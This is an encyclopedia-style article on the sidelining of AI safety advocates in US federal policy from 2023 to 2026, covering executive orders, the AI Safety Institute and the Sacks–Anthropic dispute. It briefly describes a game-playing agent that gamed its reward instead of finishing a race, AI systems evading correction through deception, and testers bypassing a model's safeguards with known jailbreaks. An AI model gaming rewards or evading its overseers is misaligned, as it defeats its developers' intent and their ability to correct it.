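# The Sidelining of AI Safety Advocates in the Second Trump Administration

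## AI safety advocates and their access to government before 2025

AI safety advocates are the researchers, organisations, officials and company staff who want government to act on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024, under President Joe Biden, some of them held federal posts, others had influence with officials, and parts of their programme became government policy. President Donald Trump's second administration, which took office in January 2025, stopped organising federal AI policy around safety, and people and companies associated with AI safety lost posts, influence and at times government business. The administration and the advocates disagree about the reasons, and observers disagree about how much of the advocates' programme survived under other names. Any answer depends on the advocates' position before 2025, when they had a good deal of contact with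 officials but very little of their programme was law.

### Two meanings of "safety"

AI safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. Catastrophic misuse is when someone uses an AI model to do large-scale harm, such as making a biological weapon without the scientific training this would otherwise require. Loss of control is when an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended and evades their attempts to correct it. Advocates expect both dangers to grow as models improve, so they focus on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They tend to ask for testing before release, notice of large training runs, and protection of model weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model.

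Other people worry about AI because of biased hiring software, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. They look mostly to civil rights, consumer and labour law, and they can point to harms that have already happened, while safety advocates mostly warn about possible future harms. Some people belong to both groups. The distinction matters because officials often call both sets of concerns "safety".

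Biden combined the safety advocates' concerns with other concerns about AI in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the most important AI document of his presidency. Its opening lines list fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and displaced workers alongside risks to national security. Its eight guiding principles include support for workers and "equity and civil rights" as well as safe and secure AI. The advocates' own agenda appears by itself only in the definitions. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyber attacks, or by escaping human control through deception.

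### What the advocates had gained by the end of 2024

The White House began by seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and trust. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, lists internal and external security testing first. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also lists protecting model weights, watermarking AI-generated audio and images, and publicly reporting what each system can and cannot do. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, according to the Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023).

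The pledges mattered to advocates as a precedent, because the leading developers had now publicly agreed that outsiders should help test their models. The pledges also came with a private meeting between company leaders and Biden, as Yao (2023) reported in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*. The leaders included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a developer known for its public warnings about severe risks. But the commitments were non-binding, and a company that broke one risked little beyond embarrassment.

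Biden went further on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. He invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

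Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so in practice this would take some weeks.

Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system behave dangerously. Until federal guidance on such tests existed, companies also had to share anything their own testers had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and whether a model might replicate itself.

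The duty had some effect. A year later, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that companies had notified the US Department of Commerce of their test results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. A rule to make such reports quarterly was still only a proposal. Because the reports went to the department, they were more useful to advocates inside government than to those outside it.

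The AI Safety Institute seemed to give advocates something more durable, an office within government. The US Department of Commerce announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after the order, as a new part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department set out the institute's original mandate, which was to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, and above all to evaluate the most advanced models. Its staff would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, give researchers places to test for emerging risks, and work with the institute that Britain was setting up at the same time. They would also develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, a task that belongs more to the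 fight against misinformation, so the institute's work covered both meanings of safety from the start.

The leadership of the US AI Safety Institute was mixed in the same way. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that bear on national security. Christiano had led the OpenAI team that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and had then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the same problem. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an "AI 'doomer'" and reported that he had once put the chance that AI development would end in doom at 50%. No other appointment of the period is a clearer case of a safety advocate holding a federal post. The US Department of Commerce's announcement,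 *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, also named Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, to work with civil society groups.

On 29 August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, study their abilities and risks with the companies, and suggest improvements. The agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

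The American and British institutes ran the first test together, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes work in four areas: biology, cyber attack, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The model solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, one fewer than the best of the older models used for comparison. The American team got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The testers gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October 2024.

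The testers stressed that safeguards are only one protection among several, that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and that their time and resources had been limited, so it would be wrong to read this as a warning that the company ignored. But if they had found something much worse, they could have told only Anthropic.

The second test, of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, involved more of the government. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped with the cyber work, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology. The model solved 18 of the same 40 challenges. By then, Biden had issued a national security memorandum that put the institute at the centre of testing advanced models across the government.

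Two summits abroad took up the same concerns. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that the closing declaration's 28 signatories, including the US and China, agreed that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The risks they listed included cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, and that the government had encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies.

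Advocates were pleased, with some reservations. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many of them write, one contributor to the thread *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* graded the declaration's wording "maybe B+". The contributor noted that the signatories did not go as far as mentioning an AI takeover, but thought the number and importance of the countries were very good and hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

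At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the US, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a framework defining the level at which a risk became "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. On paper, this was the strongest promise of the period because it covered building models as well as releasing them. However, each company set its own threshold for intolerable risk. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor.

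Governments promised less at Seoul, where 27 of them agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Raimondo also launched a network of national safety institutes there. The network's technical experts, from nine countries and the European Union, were to hold their first meeting in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, according to the think tank CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Trump won the presidential election about two weeks before the meeting date.

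### What they did not have

No company in the US needed a licence to train or release a frontier model. Biden's order required developers to report, but a developer that reported alarming results could still go ahead. Biden could not have set up a full licensing authority by executive order, because only Congress can create and fund an independent body of that kind, as the Brennan Center notes in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Congress passed no binding law on frontier models in these years.

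The institute was small and had no power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Its funding for the 2024 fiscal year was $10 million. Britain started its own institute with £100 million, more than ten times as much, according to IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* criticised the low funding and the lack of authorisation from Congress, since an agency had created the institute by administrative decision. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, a Senate bill with a section on the institute, would have provided that authorisation, but it never became law.

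The advocates' gains depended on company promises, an executive order and an institute within a federal department. A new president could cancel the order on the first day and reshape the institute soon after, without a vote in Congress.

### The Republican promise to repeal the order

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump pledged to cancel Biden's executive order on AI and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day in office (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) promised in its platform of 8 July 2024 to repeal the order, on the grounds that it held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI developers. The party wanted free speech and "Human Flourishing" to guide the development of AI instead.

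The platform does not specify which ideas. Given the rally pledge, the second reason seems to fit the passages on equity, bias and disinformation in Biden's order far better than those on weapons or loss of control, which the platform's AI passage does not mention. The first reason is broader. A requirement to report training runs burdens developers whatever its purpose, so a party that wanted fewer burdens had cause to object to it.

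Some critics objected to Biden's decision to act alone. In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of that free-market think tank argued that Biden had claimed too much authority in his 110-page order and had "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". There had been some bipartisan momentum. In January 2024, after the order, Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young joined Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich in requesting $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, according to Akin's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). Their letter counts somewhat against Thierer's claim that the order quickly politicised the issue. It also suggests that a Republican could oppose Biden's order and still want a federal office to test AI models.

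### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

The dates of the two January 2025 orders come from the US Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*) and AGORA (*Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The dates from February to June 2026 come from the Brennan Center.

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and orders an AI action plan.
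- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance speaks at the AI summit in Paris.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 1 July 2025: The Senate strikes a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
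- February 2026: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- March 2026: David Sacks leaves the post of White House AI czar.
- April 2026: Anthropic releases its Mythos model.
- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on frontier AI and security.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department directs Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.
- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its title.
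- October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI.

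## The administration's case against putting safety first

Trump kept his campaign promise on his first day in office by revoking Biden's AI order, along with many others. Three days later, he gave reasons for a new AI policy in Executive Order 14179, and his officials have since added to them. They have made five independent arguments: that an elected government may change course, that excessive rules would cripple a young industry, that China is the greater danger, that "safety" has served as cover for censorship, and that large companies gain from fear of AI.

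### Executive Order 14179 and the right to change course

Trump's short order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears in Trump's order only as part of the title of Biden's order.

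Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with or hindered the policy of dominance, as far as the law allowed. The budget director had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The three advisers had 180 days to produce a national action plan.

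The reviewers had to judge old policies by whether they helped American dominance. A programme that tested models for weapons-related abilities could pass, since national security was one of the order's aims. Trump did not mention the AI Safety Institute.

Trump also did not name any barrier or estimate what it had cost. He used stronger language in December 2025, writing in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". The word "paralyze" is hard to reconcile with the revoked order, which made developers report but left them free to release their models. It makes more sense as a prediction about the rules that might have followed.

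Trump's authority to reverse Biden's AI policy is the easiest part of the case to defend. Biden made the policy by executive order, without Congress, and Trump told voters he would undo it. Winning the election gave Trump the authority to make this decision, though it could still be a bad one.

Officials have used a similar democratic argument against state laws. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Most leading American developers are headquartered in California, so a law passed there can shape the whole industry while voters in other states have no say in it. However, Californians elect the people who write their state's laws, and Congress can replace a state law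 with a national one.

Trump has taken the argument much further. In September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). This is a different claim, because a president's right to change the rules does not imply that a president's judgement can replace them.

### Vance's speech in Paris

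Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest statement of the administration's reasons on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He began by breaking with the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, telling the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that conferences on new technology were often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that AI called for the opposite.

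Vance then set out four priorities:

- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and the US should be other countries' preferred partner.
- Governments should avoid excessive regulation.
- AI should be free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of censorship.
- AI policy should favour workers and create jobs.

In the best-known line of the speech, Vance said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The line came in a passage on energy, just after he complained that friendly countries were losing their industry and "chasing reliable power out of their nations". He said the AI future would be won by building, and he named power plants and chip factories. Trump had by then announced more than $500 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure and promised to use emergency powers to speed up permits, according to Mintz's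 *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025).

In context, the line is about what wins a technological race, and it does not claim that AI is harmless. But it presents safety work and construction as alternatives, which they mostly are not, since a developer can test a model while a utility builds a power station.

Vance ended with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword. He compared such weapons to AI, calling them "dangerous in the wrong hands" and tools for liberty in the right ones. He then conceded that his message did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters", but did not specify which concerns should stay. He argued about priorities and neither accepted nor disputed safety advocates' claims that people might lose control of an AI system or that a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

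He was close to the advocates on security. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. Advocates who want developers to guard their model weights share part of that goal.

Supporters heard a change of emphasis. Wes Hodges, who directed technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted the concession with approval. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) describes the message to Europe as a call to replace "a regressive overemphasis on AI safety" with a focus on opportunity.

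Vance also refused to sign the summit's closing statement, according to a Reuters report cited by Deseret News (2025). The US had signed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier. Vance did not mention the statement in his speech, so his reasons can only be inferred. He objected at length to foreign rules on American technology companies and called for international regimes that foster AI "rather than [strangle] it".

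### Rules and a young industry

Vance argued on economic grounds that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that AI's benefits would never arrive if rules deterred people from taking risks. His main example was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He said smaller firms face endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines under it, and that some simply block European users. He credited America's lead to its "open regulatory environment" and expected the US to receive more than half of the estimated $700 billion that would be spent on AI worldwide in 2028.

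The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described the same view more generally as a choice between the precautionary principle and "permissionless innovation". The precautionary principle requires developers to show that something new is acceptably safe before they sell it, while permissionless innovation lets people try things by default and uses the law to deal with harms as they appear. When a product hurts someone, the public can see the victim, but nobody sees the medicine or the company that a rule prevented. The case for permissionless innovation is that officials who follow public opinion will therefore tend to regulate too much.

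Vance's evidence fits this argument only loosely. His European examples, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, cover personal data and online content, not catastrophic risk, and American rules on catastrophic risk had so far consisted mostly of reports and voluntary tests. The principle itself is also incomplete, because permissionless innovation works when a society can notice a harm and correct it in time, and safety advocates are worried about harms for which that isn't possible. To answer them, a defender of the administration has to argue that such harms are very unlikely, or that early rules would do little to prevent them.

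### China as the greater danger

In Paris, Vance accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He did not name China, but Hodges had no doubt that he was referring to it. Vance also warned other governments that buying cheap, subsidised technology from such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, said at a conference in October 2025 that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise "to basically beat us in AI", Nolan reported. Krishnan warned that too much regulation could leave the field to China.

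The argument is strongest against proposals to halt or slow AI development. If American companies stop and Chinese companies continue, dangerous systems will still be built, and a hostile government will control them. The argument is much weaker against rules that barely slow anyone, such as a requirement to publish safety procedures, which does not set a developer back months against a Chinese rival.

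Dario Amodei accepted most of the premise. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that the real risk to America's lead was the sale of American chips to Chinese data centres, not a single state law covering only the largest companies. He added that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies. Amodei had already criticised the administration's handling of chip exports. Each side claimed to be the one taking China seriously, but the administration was worried about domestic regulation while Anthropic was worried about chip exports.

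### "Safety" as cover for censorship

In Paris, Vance accused governments, businesses and non-profit organisations of using AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas". His examples were image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He attacked European rules on what he called "so-called misinformation". But he accepted some rules made in the name of safety, distinguishing between stopping a predator from reaching a child online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers false.

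This complaint had some basis, because Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute's first mandate both combined work on misinformation with work on severe risks. Republicans who distrusted official judgements about misinformation had reason to distrust an institute whose remit included some of that work. But the complaint has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. If the administration had objected only to the misinformation work, it could have dropped that and kept the work on severe risks.

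Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei replied that a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than those of most other major providers. He also cited a Stanford study of how users perceive bias, in which many competing models did worse. Amodei chose which studies to cite, but the Manhattan Institute had no obvious reason to favor his company.

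Vance also pledged to ensure that American AI systems are "free from ideological bias". To keep that pledge, some official has to decide which answers are biased, and that comes close to the power Vance objected to in Europe.

### The capture argument and the exchange of October 2025

In this dispute, regulatory capture means a company's use of regulation to serve its own interest, for example by burdening smaller rivals. Vance warned of it in Paris without naming a company. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had "an incumbent advantage in the market", and that when a huge company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

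That is a sensible question, though Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, one of the incumbents, said of the Europeans at the same summit that "they don't have to regulate more" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

In May 2025, Anthropic irritated White House officials by lobbying members of Congress against a bill that would have blocked state AI laws, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). The company then became the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the end of September.

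Two weeks later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, Clark argued, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

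Clark gave several reasons for this fear. Developers grow their systems more than they design them, and do not fully understand the results. Anthropic's latest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool, though Clark added that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. He recalled an AI agent that he and Amodei had studied at OpenAI in 2016 as it learned to play a boat-racing game. It never finished the race because it could score more points by circling through the same target, even as it crashed and caught fire. The designers wanted the boat to win but had rewarded its score, and Clark saw the same problem in language models that companies train to seem helpful. Finally, AI tools were already writing some of the code used to build their successors.

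His policy requests were milder than his imagery. He wanted developers to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the public, and the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. But he also predicted a crisis and said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan.

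On 14 October, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark found the attack "perplexing". He told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules now could prevent a heavy-handed reaction like the one that had held back nuclear power. He replied on X that working with startups had changed the company's views on regulation, according to Gizmodo's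 *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

The quarrel then turned to loyalty. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) quotes him as writing that the company had chosen "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". The charge had some basis, since Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, defended it as "one of the good guys". Sacks answered that Hoffman was a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, which had no more bearing than Hoffman's remark on whether the rules helped Anthropic.

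In a statement on 21 October, Amodei wrote that he strongly agreed with Vance's recent comments on AI, and quoted the vice president's view that people should maximise the good in the technology and minimise the bad. He listed a $200 million defence agreement, Anthropic's offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios called the statement damage control, but noted that the company had not changed its positions. Amodei and Vance did agree on the sentence Amodei quoted, but almost anyone could endorse it, and the disagreement was over who should write rules and when.

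### Who gained from the rules Anthropic backed

SB 53 is the obvious test of whether Anthropic was practising regulatory capture. If the company was, the rules it supported should cost its smaller rivals more than they cost Anthropic, or protect its lead in some other way.

By Amodei's account, the law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported this exemption and had proposed an early version of it. Its own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law burdened Anthropic and its large competitors but not startups. A newcomer with huge investment and few sales could train a powerful model and still be exempt. That is a weakness for safety, but a company trying to keep newcomers out would have little reason to propose it.

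A subtler version of the charge still holds, because compliance costs do not rise in step with revenue. If the law cost each company a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and less than 0.1% for Anthropic. A fast-growing rival could also reach the threshold quickly, as Anthropic itself had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in revenue in nine months. A company that already publishes its procedures loses little when the law makes others do the same. But sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind, so the extra burden was probably small for many of Anthropic's main competitors.

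OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it", and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Their reactions are weak evidence of whether the law favored large companies. They may have been relaxed about it because it suited them, or because it required so little.

Sacks, however, was objecting to state regulation in general, not only to SB 53. A startup with customers in fifty states can suffer from a patchwork of laws even if one of them exempts it. His complaint about Anthropic was partly justified, because the company had lobbied to keep the states free to legislate. But calling it "principally responsible" is a much bigger claim. The Senate rejected the block on state laws by 99 votes to 1, and no AI company could plausibly take credit for that. Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic was behind the spread of state laws, and the company had objected to a similar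 California bill the year before.

The spending figures also give Sacks little support. Anthropic spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times its first-quarter total. OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025. Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into political committees to promote a pro-AI message in the 2026 elections. Lobbying and campaign spending have different purposes, so these sums are not directly comparable, but Anthropic was clearly not outspending the rest of the industry.

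Chip export controls would have been a better example for Sacks than SB 53. Anthropic wants the US to keep advanced chips out of Chinese data centres, and Chinese developers compete with Anthropic. A policy can benefit both national security and the company that recommends it. The revenue Anthropic gives up in China is evidence of sincerity, but it does not remove the commercial benefit.

Much of the public argument was about whether Anthropic's leaders were sincere. This is a poor guide to regulatory capture, because people can sincerely believe in a rule that also makes them money, and it is more useful to ask who gains from the rule. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and saw the dispute as a philosophical divide. Sacks thought predictions of doom and mass unemployment had failed and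 that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market, while Clark thought it was too early to conclude this about systems that might learn to improve themselves. Albergotti also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but called the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway.

The same question about financial interests applies to Sacks. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Anthropic's defenders had pointed out that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles. In July 2025, Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks co-founded, led a $22 million investment in Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Sacks and the firm said they had sold large parts of their AI and crypto holdings. A financial interest in light regulation does not make his argument wrong, any more than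 Anthropic's interests make Clark's fears unfounded.

### What Vance and Sacks have said since

Vance's later remarks are harder to sort into a single position. In May 2026 he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. In a podcast interview reported in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026), he said a burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable, and he called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". The podcast remarks express moral unease about how people treat the technology and have little to do with the advocates' worries about weapons or loss of control.

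The capture argument returned in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman wrote that people could lose control of the future to AI. Trump dismissed such concerns as a "hoax", Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* reported. Vance, more mildly, told reporters that Americans should not be scared, and that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". His suspicion was more persuasive here than it had been against SB 53, because if all developers slow down together under government supervision, the leading companies keep their lead.

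Sacks had left the post of AI czar in March, although CBS News still called him a top Trump adviser. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted developers to be held in check by product liability law, which lets people sue over harmful products, rather than by government approval. This is a good test of the companies' sincerity, but it overlooks the risk that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

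Sacks also thought the fears were overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). When Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

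Vance meanwhile began to warn of a "Frankenstein", according to CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026). *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) treated this as a half-sceptical act for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. That may be right, but we cannot infer what policy a politician will support from his motive for a warning.

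Vance explained his policy more fully at the end of September, after a White House meeting with technology leaders. He complained of "doomerism" and said that a takeover by killer robots, as in the *Terminator* films, was "just not gonna happen". He also said that frontier models had a "remarkable ability to enable hackers to hack into systems", according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He wanted to start with competition, better cyber defences and existing liability law, and to add rules only if those failed. He added that regulations "can actually make us safer" if they were written carefully.

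Vance rejected one of the advocates' two main fears and accepted a version of the other. The remaining disagreement over misuse is largely about timing. Courts impose liability after someone has been harmed, and the threat of it deters a company only up to what the company can pay. That may be enough for a faulty product. It is less reassuring for an attack on a power grid, where a court would also have to decide how much of a hacker's crime to blame on the developer, or for a pandemic, where no company could pay the damages.

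Vance has shifted most on workers. In Paris he promised that AI "will never replace human beings" and criticised industry leaders for talking as if it would. By December 2026 he was warning that AI could produce extreme inequality, according to RIA Novosti's *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026). Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026) reported that he made the remarks at Samford University in Alabama, where he said Americans could in effect become wage slaves in their own country.

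## The advocates' complaint and the reply that their aims survived

Safety advocates dispute the administration's arguments, but many also object to how it makes decisions. They say it has shut out the people who understand severe AI risks, and that this would be dangerous even if every argument against a particular rule were right. Several safety-minded analysts have argued instead that the administration dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the work.

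### The exclusion view

The advocates' first complaint is about expertise. According to the Brennan Center, which has made the fullest case that safety advocates were excluded, the Trump administration has cut the staff of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. Yet in June 2026 Trump made CISA one of three agencies in charge of setting up classified tests of frontier models. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run its AI testing center, then replaced him within days.

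The cuts at CISA fell on cybersecurity officials, not on AI safety advocates as such. They are good evidence that the government lost some of its ability to judge AI models, but they do little to show that it set out to exclude the AI safety movement. The replacement of Burns fits the complaint better. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that people attributed the replacement partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic.

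Advocates also object to who gives advice in their place. David Sacks, the former AI czar, co-chairs PCAST, the president's outside council of science advisers. Basu (2026) noted in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that its members include the investors Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg and the head of Meta, Mark Zuckerberg. Friedberg and Sacks co-host the podcast *All-In*, and a third host was a possible choice for the new post of AI czar. People who invest in AI or sell it have a stake in how strictly the government treats it.

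The June order is the best evidence that such advice changes policy. A draft gave the government 90 days to examine a new model before release. Trump cut this to 30 days after Sacks and industry leaders objected that 90 was far too long in this field and would help China. They may have been right, but no safety advocate outside government is known to have had a comparable effect on the order.

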